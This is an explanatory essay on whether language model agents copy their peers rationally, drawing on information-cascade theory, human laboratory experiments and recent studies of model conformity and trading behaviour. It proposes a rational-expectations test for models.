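# Whether language model agents copy their peers rationally or herd without good reason

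## When following others is rational

A language model agent is a program in which a language model reads a text and writes a reply, and other software turns the reply into an action, such as a trade, a diagnosis, a web search or a message to another program. Developers often run several agents on one task, and an agent may see the others' answers before giving its own. This can lead to herding, in which many agents make the same choice because they saw others make it. Herding can be rational or irrational. A visitor to an unfamiliar town who picks the fuller of two restaurants is herding, and may be right to, since the other diners may know something about the food. In the early 1990s, economists worked out when this kind of copying is rational and how it can still end badly, and their models also provide a standard for judging language model agents.

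An agent learns about its peers through its prompt, the text that the model reads before it replies. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), a study of simulated social networks, an agent deciding whether to share a post learns only how many of its contacts have already shared it. In other systems, an agent sees how its peers worded their judgments, and the wording alone can affect its decision. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper on groups of agents that approve or deny applications, reports that hedged phrases such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" raised denial rates by 23% compared with neutral wording of identical data. Peers can also send their reasons, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that an agent that has found a correct step can present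 an argument that its peers can verify.

Someone who gets the same answer from ten agents will be inclined to treat it as ten pieces of evidence. If nine of the agents copied the first, there is only one piece of evidence. Whether each of the nine was wrong to copy is a separate question that takes some arithmetic to answer.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the probabilities of two rival answers. If A is right with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, the odds are 4:1 for A. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, is simplest in this form:

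odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if A is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if B is right. If an agent's private signal (its own evidence, before it sees what others chose) points to the right answer two times in three, a signal for A has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2. Each A signal doubles the odds for A, and each B signal halves them. The agent maximizes its chance of being right by choosing A when the odds are above 1:1 and B when they are below.

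If the odds start even and the signals are independent, only the difference between the two counts matters. Two A signals against one B signal give odds of 2:1 in favour of A, while twenty against ten give odds of 1,024:1, although the fraction in favour of A is the same. A rational agent should therefore respond to the number of peers it sees as well as the fraction that agree. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* found that language model agents do respond to the number, since predictions of how far a post spreads went wrong when they relied only on the fraction of contacts who had shared it. However, there is no right answer about whether to share a post, so the result cannot show that the agents give the number its proper weight.

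### The models of 1992

Two papers published in 1992 applied this arithmetic to people who choose one after another. Each person has a private signal and sees what earlier people chose, but not their signals. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) uses the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Of 100 people, 99 have signals in favour of B, all of equal quality, and the one person with a signal for A arrives first. She goes to A. The second person infers the first one's signal, which cancels out her own and leaves only the initial 51% chance in favour of A. She goes to A too, as she would have done whatever her signal was. The third person therefore learns nothing from the second one's choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 end up in A, although their combined signals make it practically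 certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, obtained a similar result without the initial tilt. Suppose that A and B are equally likely at the outset and that every signal is right two times in three. The first agent chooses A. It had only its signal to go by, so everyone can infer that the signal was A, and the public odds (those an onlooker would compute from the choices alone) rise to 2:1 in favor of A. A second agent with an A signal also chooses A, while one with a B signal faces odds of 1:1 and is indifferent. If an indifferent agent follows its own signal, as Banerjee assumes, a second choice of A reveals a second A signal, and the public odds reach 4:1.

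Now the third agent receives a signal for B, which reduces the odds in favour of A from 4:1 to 2:1. The agent should still choose A, against its own signal, because A will be right two times in three. The rule for ties changes the odds but not this choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch let an indifferent agent toss a coin, which makes the second agent's choice of A weaker evidence, since that agent could have received a B signal and then chosen A by coin toss. The public odds are then 2.5:1, and the third agent's B signal reduces them to 1.25:1, which still favours A.

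The fourth agent sees three As. It can work out that the third agent would have chosen A with either signal, so the third choice was equally probable whether A or B is right. That choice has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the public odds stay at 4:1. The same holds for later agents, so ten As in a row still give odds of 4:1, whereas ten separate A signals would have given 1,024:1. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) uses logarithms, which turn multiplying odds into adding, so each choice moves the public log-odds by a fixed step until a cascade starts, after which the value stays constant. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) states, for its own version of the model, that a rational reader of such a history counts only the actions taken up to the start of the cascade.

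In these models, an information cascade begins at the point in a sequence after which all agents make the same choice regardless of their private signals. Cascades tend to begin early. If private signals are right two times in three, the first two agents start a cascade with probability 5/9, and the chance that ten agents choose without starting one is below 2%. When the first two agents agree, they are wrong one time in five, and every later agent then makes the same wrong choice.

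None of the followers has reasoned badly. An agent acting alone in this example would be right 67% of the time, while one late in the sequence is right 80% of the time (71% under the coin-toss rule). But the group could do better still by pooling its signals, since a hundred independent signals of the same quality would identify the right answer more than 999 times in 1,000. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculated that agents who see only actions get less than half of the gain that seeing all the signals would bring. The outcome also depends on the order in which the signals arrive. Two A signals followed by two B signals lead everyone to choose A, while the reverse order leads everyone to choose B.

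Banerjee called this problem a herd externality. The second diner does what is best for herself, but her choice hides her signal from everyone behind her. If she had followed her signal, the third diner would have seen her choose B and chosen B too, and so would everyone after that.

For the same reason, a cascade is easy to break. The odds for A stay at 4:1 however long the row of As grows. An agent whose signal for B is right nine times in ten should choose B, because that signal brings the odds to 4:9. If later agents know how good its evidence is, they learn something new from its choice. But if the first agent's signal is known to be even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second agent and all later ones should defer to the first. The entire sequence then rests on a single signal, as the 2021 survey notes.

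Cascades of this kind also require coarse messages, such as a choice between two options, which doesn't show how strongly an agent favours the one it picks. If each agent could instead report a finely graded probability, its report would shift slightly with its signal. Later agents could then recover the signal, and evidence would keep accumulating. Language model agents can usually write more than a bare choice, so a designer can avoid these cascades, provided that each report reflects what the agent found by itself.

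### Other reasons why agents agree

Agents can herd, making a long run of identical choices, without being in a cascade. When signals differ in strength, ten agents may follow one another even though any of them would have chosen differently given strong enough evidence. Each further choice then still carries some information, though less and less. Because this kind of herding and a cascade produce the same choices, Çelen and Kariv (2004) elicited their laboratory subjects' beliefs as well as their decisions to tell the two apart in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*.

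Work on language models often uses "cascade" more loosely. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* uses it for the spread of a post through a network. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* counts a cascade when earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence in the application does. This second paper reports that small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. It concludes that later agents pass on the first agent's decision unchanged. That may well be right, but large models that all read an application the same way would also almost always agree and leave one another's errors uncorrected. Telling the two explanations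 apart requires an independent baseline, which is what the same agents choose when they see no peer outputs.

Agents may also copy for approval. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational influence, which leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality, from normative influence, which leads people to conform to what others expect, whatever they themselves believe. The arithmetic above includes only informational influence.

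In their experiment, students matched a line with one of three others after learning the answers of three supposed fellow subjects, who were unanimously and plainly wrong on 12 of every 18 judgments. Over two series of 18, students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the false majority. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. Other students, also behind partitions, were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, and they made 12.47. The others' answers were no better evidence in this condition, and the prize rewarded accuracy, so the extra errors are hard to explain as a use of information. Seven of the fifteen students in this condition spontaneously mentioned feeling obligated to the group.

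The 5.92 errors behind partitions are more ambiguous. Deutsch and Gerard took them as a sign that people treat others' judgments as evidence even when the pressure to conform is largely gone. But they also admitted that many of these students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so some pressure probably remained. They pointed out that a person may change a judgment because a trusted measuring instrument gave a different reading, and nobody would call that conformity. This comparison applies rather well to machines. If an agent yields to three peers more readily than to an instrument of the same known accuracy, something other than information is influencing it.

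Finally, agents can agree without seeing each other's answers, because they have the same facts or learned the same mistakes. This is common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they are more accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

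A standard formula turns such correlation into a number of independent votes. If N agents have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The agents count as fully independent votes when the correlation ρ is zero and as a single vote when it is one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined nine language models that graded answers and found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6. The estimate varies with the models and the task. For a panel of ten, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.206 and 3.51 effective votes, and a panel of 16 drawn from five model families came to about 4.7. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows mathematically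 that adding voters reduces the uncertainty in a vote only down to a level set by the correlation, so a large panel can remain unreliable.

### Over-following and under-following

An agent can depart from the rational choice by over-following or under-following its peers. It over-follows when it copies them although the available evidence favours its own signal. Suppose one peer, who is right two times in three, has chosen A, and the agent has evidence for B that is right four times in five. The odds for A are 2:1 times 1:4, or 1:2, so copying is a mistake. The agent under-follows when it keeps to its own signal although the evidence favours its peers' choice, as the third agent in the worked example would by choosing B.

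Both errors are judged by the evidence an agent had, not by whether its choice turned out to be right. An agent that follows its predecessors into a wrong cascade has made neither error. One that clings to a weak signal has under-followed, even if it turns out to be right. Under-following may even help the group. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a second agent that slightly overrates its own signal, so it follows that signal when it should be indifferent, instead of tossing a coin. Its choice then always reveals what it saw, and everyone from the third agent onwards decides better on average. A designer who cares about the group's answer might therefore want agents to copy less than is rational for each of them. Banerjee likewise showed that people might agree in advance to keep the first few choosers from seeing one another's choices. This does not change the best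 choice for a single agent with given evidence.

Judging that an agent copied its peers without good reason requires knowing how accurate the agent is, how accurate its peers are, and how much the peers depend on one another. In the worked example, where two peers have chosen A and the agent's own signal points to B, changing any one of these can change whether the agent should copy them.

| Situation | Odds for A from the two peers | Effect of the agent's own B signal | Resulting odds for A | Rational choice |
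|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signals right 2 times in 3, peers' signals independent | 4:1 | 1:2 | 2:1 | A |
| Agent's own signal right 9 times in 10 | 4:1 | 1:9 | 4:9 | B |
| Peers' signals right only 55% of the time | about 3:2 | 1:2 | about 3:4 | B |
| Second peer merely copied the first | 2:1 | 1:2 | 1:1 | Either |

These quantities are seldom known outside the laboratory. An experimenter can fix them by giving each agent a signal of stated accuracy, or estimate them by first letting each model answer alone and then recording who saw whose answer. Even then, the peers may not behave as the theory assumes. The 4:1 figure holds only if the second agent would have chosen B after a B signal, and both people and models make mistakes. Economists have dealt with this in people by pooling many experiments and measuring how often following others was actually the better choice. Much of the work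 on language models reports a simpler measure, the conformity rate, which is the share of trials in which an agent gives the same answer as its peers. A conformity rate of 90% would be too low for the agent in the table's first row and far too high for the agent in the second.

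## The rational expectations test in people, and how to run it on models

Economists first tested the cascade models of 1992 in an urn experiment, reported in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997). People guessed one after another which of two urns the balls were drawn from. Each person privately saw one ball, knew the earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct guess. If one urn holds two red balls and one white, and the other holds two white and one red, each draw points to the right urn two times in three, as in the earlier worked example. Cascades usually formed when the early guesses matched.

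This doesn't settle whether people followed others when they should have. Two matching guesses are weaker evidence than the theory assumes if the second person guessed carelessly or copied the first. An experimenter who counts every departure from the theory as a mistake will therefore misjudge some good decisions.

### Thirteen experiments pooled

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, avoided this problem by counting actual outcomes instead of using theoretical odds. He pooled 13 experiments and grouped the choices by situation, so that everyone in a group had played the same version of the game, seen the same sequence of earlier choices and received the same private signal. He then counted how often the signal in each group was wrong. With only two possible answers, that share is the probability that contradicting the signal is right. Since a correct guess pays a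 fixed prize and a wrong one pays nothing, it also measures the payoff of contradicting. Mistakes by earlier players lower this payoff when their choices go against the signal, so players aren't penalised for allowing for those mistakes.

An agent has rational expectations if its beliefs about others match how they really behave. Such an agent contradicts its own signal when the payoff of doing so is above 0.5 and follows its signal when that payoff is below 0.5. The rational expectations test checks whether people do this, allowing for random mistakes. If people make fewer mistakes when a mistake would lower their payoff more, the share who contradict their signal rises along an S-shaped curve as the payoff of contradicting it rises, and the curve still passes through one half at a payoff of 0.5. The crossing point is the payoff at which half of the agents contradict their signal. A crossing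 point above 0.5 indicates under-following, and one below 0.5 indicates over-following.

People followed others less than rational expectations would imply. The average person contradicted a private signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded about 2:1, rather than 1:1. On the scale of payoffs, this threshold was 0.68. When contradicting the signal was the better choice, people did so only 44% of the time. According to Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper, they earned 53% of the possible payoffs in these situations, barely more than random choice would have earned.

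As one of several checks in his web appendix, Weizsäcker repeated the analysis on groups with more than 10, more than 30 and more than 100 choices, because payoffs are unreliable in groups with only a few. On the straight lines he fitted to these data, the share of people contradicting their signal reaches one half at payoffs of about 0.75, 0.73 and 0.66. So the apparent reluctance shrinks as the measurements improve, but doesn't disappear. At a payoff of exactly 0.5, the share on the same lines is 30% to 33%.

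The appendix also reports separate results for people who saw a unanimous run of earlier choices. The first few people in these runs mostly followed their own signals, but later ones learned fairly quickly to follow the others, and their curve came close to the rational one. After mixed histories, people contradicted their signals much less often than they should have.

### A flaw in the estimate

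Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, pointed out a drawback of counting how often signals were wrong. The experimenters had told people how accurate the signals were, but Weizsäcker's count in effect estimates this accuracy again from the signals that happened to be drawn. In a small group, chance can distort that estimate badly.

Suppose twelve people each choose first in a separate round, with signals that are right two times in three. All twelve should follow their signals. But about 7% of the time, seven or more of the twelve signals will be wrong by chance. The count would then put the payoff of contradicting their signals at 7/12 (0.58) or higher, and all twelve would appear to have been wrong to follow them. In four versions of the game in the pooled data, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that the first person's estimated payoff from contradicting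 their signal was above one half, which cannot be right.

Chance also produces errors in the other direction, but these don't cancel out the first kind. A group that lands above 0.5 by chance is made up of people who were right to follow their own signals, so it lowers the share of contradictions on that side of the graph. This flattens the curve and moves its crossing point to the right.

To see how much this matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated what players would do if they judged every payoff correctly but made random slips, less often when a slip would lose them more. The true crossing point for such players is 0.5. Weizsäcker's method put it at about 0.66 for players who slip often, very close to the 0.68 he had found in people, and at 0.56 for players who seldom slip. The method also understated how often players made the better choice when contradicting their own information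 paid. It gave 47% instead of 56% for those who slip often, and 61% instead of 88% for those who seldom slip. The test could therefore reject rational expectations for players who had them.

To fix this, they used the stated accuracy of the signals and estimated only how people chose. They applied this method to 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people in 13 experiments, a dataset that overlaps about 95% with Weizsäcker's. The crossing point fell from 0.68 to 0.61, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. People contradicted their own signal 60% of the time, instead of 44%, when that was the better choice, and followed it 92% of the time when following it was better.

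People also lost less money than Weizsäcker's paper had suggested. When they should have followed others, they earned 87% of what the best choice would have brought, and when they should have followed their own signals, they earned 93%. However, the 87% is only modestly better than chance. If contradicting one's own signal wins 65% of the time, a coin toss wins 50% of the time and so earns 77% of what the best choice would. The 87% also isn't comparable with the 53% in the working paper, which appears to be a share of all the prizes on offer.

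Even with the better estimates, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues decisively rejected rational expectations. They also confirmed that people chose worse when earlier choices went against their own signal, even after accounting for the stakes. But they disagreed about why people did better after a unanimous run. In their estimates, the reason was that such runs are more valuable evidence, not that they are easy to interpret.

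How reluctant people are to follow others is still uncertain. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues mention another of their experiments, with almost 20,000 observations, in which people's bias towards their own signal nearly vanished. They argue for more experiments this large, because a payoff estimate depends on the number of observations in one version of the game, and pooling many small experiments does not increase that number.

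### People who herd too much

Most of the pooled experiments gave everyone signals of similar quality, so they could not show what people do when their own evidence is much better than their predecessors'. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) tested this in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*. Seven people guessed in public, one after another, with signals that were right 67% of the time. Eight others watched these guesses and made their own in private, with signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time.

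Someone with an 86% signal should never follow the crowd in this game. The signal has a likelihood ratio of 6:1, while the public guesses, however long the run, never carried more information than two of the weaker signals, which have a combined ratio of 4:1. One answer was slightly more probable from the start (55%), but this raises the crowd's odds to only 4.9:1 when the crowd favours that answer.

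The average person with an 86% signal still followed the majority when guesses against their signal outnumbered guesses for it by at least four. These people would have earned more without seeing anyone else's guesses. People with 57% signals made the opposite mistake. After a single contrary guess, the odds favoured contradicting their signal by 1.75:1, but they did so only slightly more than half the time, which puts their crossing point in this situation just below 0.64.

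A single crossing point for a whole population can therefore hide large errors. If people under-follow with weak evidence and over-follow with strong evidence, the average may look almost rational. People also differ. In one of the paper's later experiments, March and Ziegelmeyer classified 34% of participants as conformists, who tended to herd too much, and 49% as dissenters, who relied too heavily on their own signals.

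Three follow-up experiments were run to find the causes of excessive herding. In the first, participants saw the other players' signals themselves, so they did not need to interpret anyone's behaviour. The average participant with an 86% signal still went against it when the odds were 1.4:1 in its favour, which implies a crossing point of about 0.42 or lower. People thus herd too much partly because they fail to weigh one strong piece of evidence correctly against several weak ones. In the second experiment, participants saw guesses by computer players that they knew chose rationally. Excessive herding increased, which suggests that people also read too much into each guess. In the third, the guesses came from other people. Participants' doubts about those people's judgment reduced excessive herding, but the same doubts also explained most of why participants with weaker signals were reluctant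 to follow others.

Copying can help even when peers know nothing that the agent doesn't. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) placed people in groups of eight and had them guess the majority colour of balls in an urn over 20 rounds. Each person drew one ball per round, and it matched the majority colour 60% of the time. Some groups saw all eight members' draws. Others also saw everyone's past guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn, so fully rational people would have done equally well in both conditions, but the people who could see guesses chose better. They relied on the guesses most when the numbers of red and green balls were nearly equal and the majority was hard to work out.

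Agranov and colleagues suggest that this may be because the guesses let people benefit from others' work in adding up the draws. An agent that may misread its own evidence can likewise check its reading against the answer of a peer with the same evidence. The groups that saw only draws took part online, while half of the groups that saw both draws and guesses took part in a laboratory. But the groups that saw both behaved very similarly in the two settings, so the setting probably doesn't explain the result.

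In a second comparison, people saw only their own draws, with or without the others' past guesses. Again, those who saw the guesses did better. But among them, groups of eight did no better than groups of four, although larger groups did do better when everyone could see all the draws and guesses. This fits the idea that much of the information behind a choice can't be recovered from the choice alone.

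The results of these experiments are more complicated than the 2:1 figure suggests. People follow others too little in ordinary cascade games, though estimates of how much vary, and too much when a crowd opposes strong private evidence. If people are bad at reading evidence, some copying that looks unjustified may improve their choices.

### The procedure for language models

Experimenters can run the same test on language models, in some ways more cleanly. A human participant plays a limited number of rounds and remembers earlier ones, but an experimenter can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times without it remembering the others. March and Ziegelmeyer approximated this by asking people how they would respond, given the same signal, to several different sequences of guesses.

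The experimenter first chooses a question with two possible answers and a known starting probability for each, then draws private signals of known accuracy. A correct answer should score one point and a wrong answer zero. Having two answers and a single prize lets the experimenter judge choices without knowing how subjects feel about risk. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues left out a trading experiment with three possible actions because they would have needed to know this to judge the choices.

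The next task is to measure how the peers behave. For every history that a peer might face, the experimenter runs the peer model many times with a signal for A and many times with a signal for B, and records how often it chooses A. Call these two shares f_A and f_B, and let q be the accuracy of the peer's signal. Then:

chance that the peer chooses A if A is right = q × f_A + (1 − q) × f_B

chance that the peer chooses A if B is right = (1 − q) × f_A + q × f_B

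Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of that choice. The ratio is 2, as in the earlier example, for a peer that always follows its signal (f_A is 1 and f_B is 0), and 1 for a peer in a cascade. For a peer that chose B, the experimenter uses the shares of runs in which it chose B.

Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio for each earlier choice, and then by the ratio for the agent's own signal, gives the odds for A. If the agent's signal points to B, these are the odds in favour of contradicting it, and the payoff of contradicting is

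odds / (1 + odds)

This is the corrected estimate of Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, written in odds. Everything in it except f_A and f_B is fixed by the experimenter.

Finally, the experimenter runs the model many times on each combination of history and signal and records how often it contradicts its signal. Each combination becomes one point on a graph, with the payoff of contradicting the signal on the horizontal axis and the share of runs in which the model did so on the vertical axis. The crossing point is the payoff at which a curve fitted to these points reaches one half.

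The experiment is a manageable size. Six agents choosing in turn between two answers can face 63 different histories of earlier choices, including the empty one, and two possible signals make 126 situations. Running each situation 200 times takes 25,200 answers, somewhat fewer than the 30,683 human decisions in the pooled data. If the share of runs choosing a given answer in one situation is near one half, its standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points.

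### One history with invented numbers

Suppose A and B are equally likely at first, and each signal is right two times in three. The model under test sees that two peers have chosen A, but its own signal points to B. The numbers that follow are invented.

When choosing first, the peer model picks A in 95% of runs with an A signal and in 5% of runs with a B signal. When choosing second, after seeing its predecessor pick A, it picks A in 98% of runs with an A signal and in 40% of runs with a B signal. So it sometimes copies its predecessor against its own signal.

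| What the model under test sees | Chance if A is right | Chance if B is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First peer chooses A | 0.650 | 0.350 | 1.86 |
| Second peer chooses A | 0.787 | 0.593 | 1.33 |
| Own signal points to B | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.50 |

The three ratios multiply to 1.23, so the payoff of contradicting is 1.23/2.23, or 0.55. The model should therefore choose A, though the advantage is small. If it chooses A in only 30% of 200 runs, it follows its peers too rarely in this situation.

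Now suppose that the second peer copies more readily and picks A in 90% of runs with a B signal. Its choice then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.03, and the payoff of contradicting drops to 0.49. Keeping to B is now slightly better, even though the history and the signal are the same as before. A model that chooses A in 30% of runs now makes the better choice in the other 70%, but its conformity rate is 30% in both cases.

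One history gives only one point on the graph, but varying the accuracy of the model's own signal gives more. With the first set of peers, when the signal is right 55%, 60%, 67%, 75%, 80% and 90% of the time, the payoffs from contradicting it are 0.67, 0.62, 0.55, 0.45, 0.38 and 0.21. A model that starts to contradict its signal more than half the time when the payoff is between 0.62 and 0.67 needs too much evidence from its peers, while one that starts between 0.38 and 0.45 needs too little. Since people followed others too little when their own signals were weak and too much when they were strong, an experimenter should also vary the histories and plot each level of accuracy separately.

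### Details that could mislead

The test assumes that an agent knows how its peers behave. People in the laboratory could learn something about their peers over repeated rounds, but a model starting with a fresh prompt cannot. If a model ignores two unreliable peers, it may have guessed correctly that they were unreliable, or it may give little weight to peers in general. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by running the test with and without a record of the peers' past choices and results.

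March and Ziegelmeyer's sequence of experiments would help to identify the source of a model's errors. The model could first see the other agents' signals, then choices by simple programs that it is told are rational, and finally choices by real peer models. Errors in the first condition come from weighing evidence badly. Additional errors in the second come from misreading what a choice implies, and those added in the third come from wrong beliefs about the peers.

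A model may also prefer the option listed first, or the one called A, whatever the evidence. Swapping the labels in half of the runs removes this effect from the average. If the settings make a model give the same answer every time, the share in each situation will be either 0 or 1. Repeating the same prompt then adds no information, but using many histories and several wordings of the task can still produce a curve.

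Some models will have no crossing point. The curve stays at zero for a model that always follows its own signal, and at one half for a model that chooses at random. The experimenter should therefore look at the shape of the curve before reporting a single number. Each model should also have its own graph, because a group of conformists and dissenters could have an average crossing point of 0.5 even though none of its members is rational.

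Urn problems are common in textbooks, so a model may recognise one and apply the arithmetic it has seen there. Good performance would then be weak evidence of how well an agent judges a diagnosis or a piece of code, where nobody states how accurate the signals are. For such tasks, the experimenter can use the model's independent baseline as its private signal, but must then estimate that signal's accuracy, which brings back the flaw in Weizsäcker's method. Measuring accuracy on a large, separate set of questions would reduce the problem. The result of Agranov and colleagues also applies here, because two models with the same documents may read them differently, so the second model's answer can be useful even though it rests on no new evidence.

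### What researchers have run so far

No published study appears to carry out the full test on language models, although one may exist under another name. The closest is *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), which adapts the cascade design to nine models. Each model acts as a clinician, a defence lawyer or an investment analyst. It receives one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, with a stated accuracy of 66.7%, 55% or 70% depending on the task. In some trials the clue and the advice cancel out exactly, so contradicting the clue has a payoff of 0.5. On average, the models contradicted it in 46% of these trials in the medical task, 39% in the investment task and 60% in the legal task.

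In Weizsäcker's fitted lines, the share for people was 30% to 33% when the payoff was even, so these models seem less attached to their private evidence than people were. But a rational agent is indifferent at that point and may choose either answer, so the shares alone are not evidence of an error. The models also differed widely from one another. The important measure is how quickly each model switches as the payoff moves away from 0.5. When the evidence favoured one option, the models usually chose it, but the published averages combine trials in which this meant contradicting the private clue with trials in which it meant following it, so a crossing point can't be calculated from them.

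The advisers in this study were also lines in a prompt that stated their accuracy. The benchmark treats their decisions as independent, but real agents that answer in sequence may have copied one another. To turn the study into the full test, researchers would have to replace the advisers with recorded choices of actual models and compute the payoffs from those models' behaviour.

*How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (2025) is less relevant to this test, despite its title. Six agents built on the Qwen family of models predict how many of them will attend a conference that becomes more valuable as more agents attend. They see past attendance but have no private signals about a hidden fact, so joining the crowd can't contradict an agent's own signal. An agent may want to join because the crowd itself makes attending worthwhile.

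## Trading and diagnosis experiments in which the best choice is known

Two studies of language models come close to the full rational expectations test, because the experimenters fixed the accuracy of every signal. We can therefore calculate what an agent should have done and compare that with what it did. In one study, a trading game, the models almost completely ignored other traders. In the other, the models had to combine a clue with advisers' opinions, and they gave the opinions considerable weight.

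### The trading game

In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2009), Cipriani and Guarino had 32 finance professionals in London trade in groups of eight. The game comes from a model by Avery and Zemsky (1998) and has one asset, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. A white signal suggests that the asset is worth 100 and a blue signal that it is worth 0, and each signal is right 70% of the time.

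In each of eight rounds, every trader says whether they would buy, sell or stay out after a white signal and after a blue one. A computer then picks one trader who hasn't traded yet, draws that trader's signal and carries out the matching choice. The others see the trade but not the signal. A buyer earns the asset's value minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus the value. Because traders answer for both signals, the experimenter can see whether their choices depend on the signal.

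Unlike in the urn games, the price moves. A computerised market maker sets it at the expected value of the asset, given the trades so far. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by a likelihood ratio, and each sale divides them by the same number. If m is the probability that a trade comes from someone with a signal, and other traders buy, sell or stay out at random, the ratio is

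(0.7m + (1 − m)/3) / (0.3m + (1 − m)/3)

The game has three versions, which differ in how the price responds:

- Responsive price: the market maker knows that every trader has a signal, so m is 1 and the ratio is 2.33.
- Sluggish price: the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to change the asset's value. Even if something has, a trader has a signal only 95% of the time. So m is about 0.14 and the ratio is 1.17. But a trader who receives a signal knows that something has happened, and should use an m of 0.95, which gives a ratio of 2.26.
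- Fixed price: the price stays at 50 whatever people do.

With a responsive price, a trader should always follow their own signal, because the price already reflects everything that earlier trades revealed and the signal is the only new information. With a sluggish price, the market maker underrates earlier trades, and a trader can profit by giving them more weight than the market maker does. The table shows what the asset is worth to someone with a bad (blue) signal, assuming that everyone before them followed their own signal.

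| Purchases minus sales | Responsive price | Value given a bad signal | Sluggish price | Value given a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 54 | 49 |
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 58 | 69 |
| 3 | 93 | 84 | 62 | 83 |

A trader with a bad signal should always sell when the price is responsive, because the asset's expected value given that signal is always below the price. When the price is sluggish, the expected value rises above it once purchases lead by two, and the trader should buy despite the signal. Herding also becomes the best choice at a lead of two when the price is fixed at 50. The fixed-price version is close to the cascade game of 1992, and Cipriani and Guarino had tested it on students in an earlier paper.

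Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro in all three versions. They first circulated this Federal Reserve work in September 2025 and presented it again in June 2026 with the same four models, so there are no results for newer ones. In each session, eight copies of one model traded with one another for eight rounds. Each model played four sessions per version, making 256 decisions. Before each decision, an agent saw the price, the trades so far, and its own earlier choices and reasons.

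### Models that ignore the other traders

Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the trader would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. The models did this more often than the professionals in both versions that the professionals played.

| Decision | People, responsive price | Models, responsive price | People, sluggish price | Models, sluggish price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal either way | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
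| Follow one signal, stay out on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Stay out on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

With a responsive price, following the signal is the best choice in theory, so the 61% average seems to be a real advantage over people. But the rate varied widely between models. Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro followed theirs in only 37% and 38%.

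Hansen and Lee use the term cascade for when a trader would make the same trade whichever signal they received. When the models did this, they always traded against the majority, selling after a run of purchases or buying after a run of sales. People sometimes traded against the majority and sometimes with it. Cipriani and Guarino had not published how often people did each, so Hansen and Lee used a simulation to estimate that 8.9% of people's decisions went against the market and 4.9% went with it. In the rest, neither side was ahead.

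One of their examples makes the models' mistake clear. Two agents chose to buy at a price of 15.52 even if their signal was bad. One of them explained that a bad signal leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, so it must be worth 30, and 15.52 is a bargain. The agent had left out the sales that had pushed the price down. Two more sales than purchases, which is what a price of 15.52 implies, make the odds 49:9 that the asset is worthless. A bad signal raises them to 343:27, which puts the asset's value at 7.30. The agent expected to gain about 14 lire, the game's currency, and should have expected to lose about 8. (The trade history printed with this example has three more sales than purchases, for which the price should already have been 7.30, so either the history or the price is probably a misprint. The agent's mistake is the same in both cases.)

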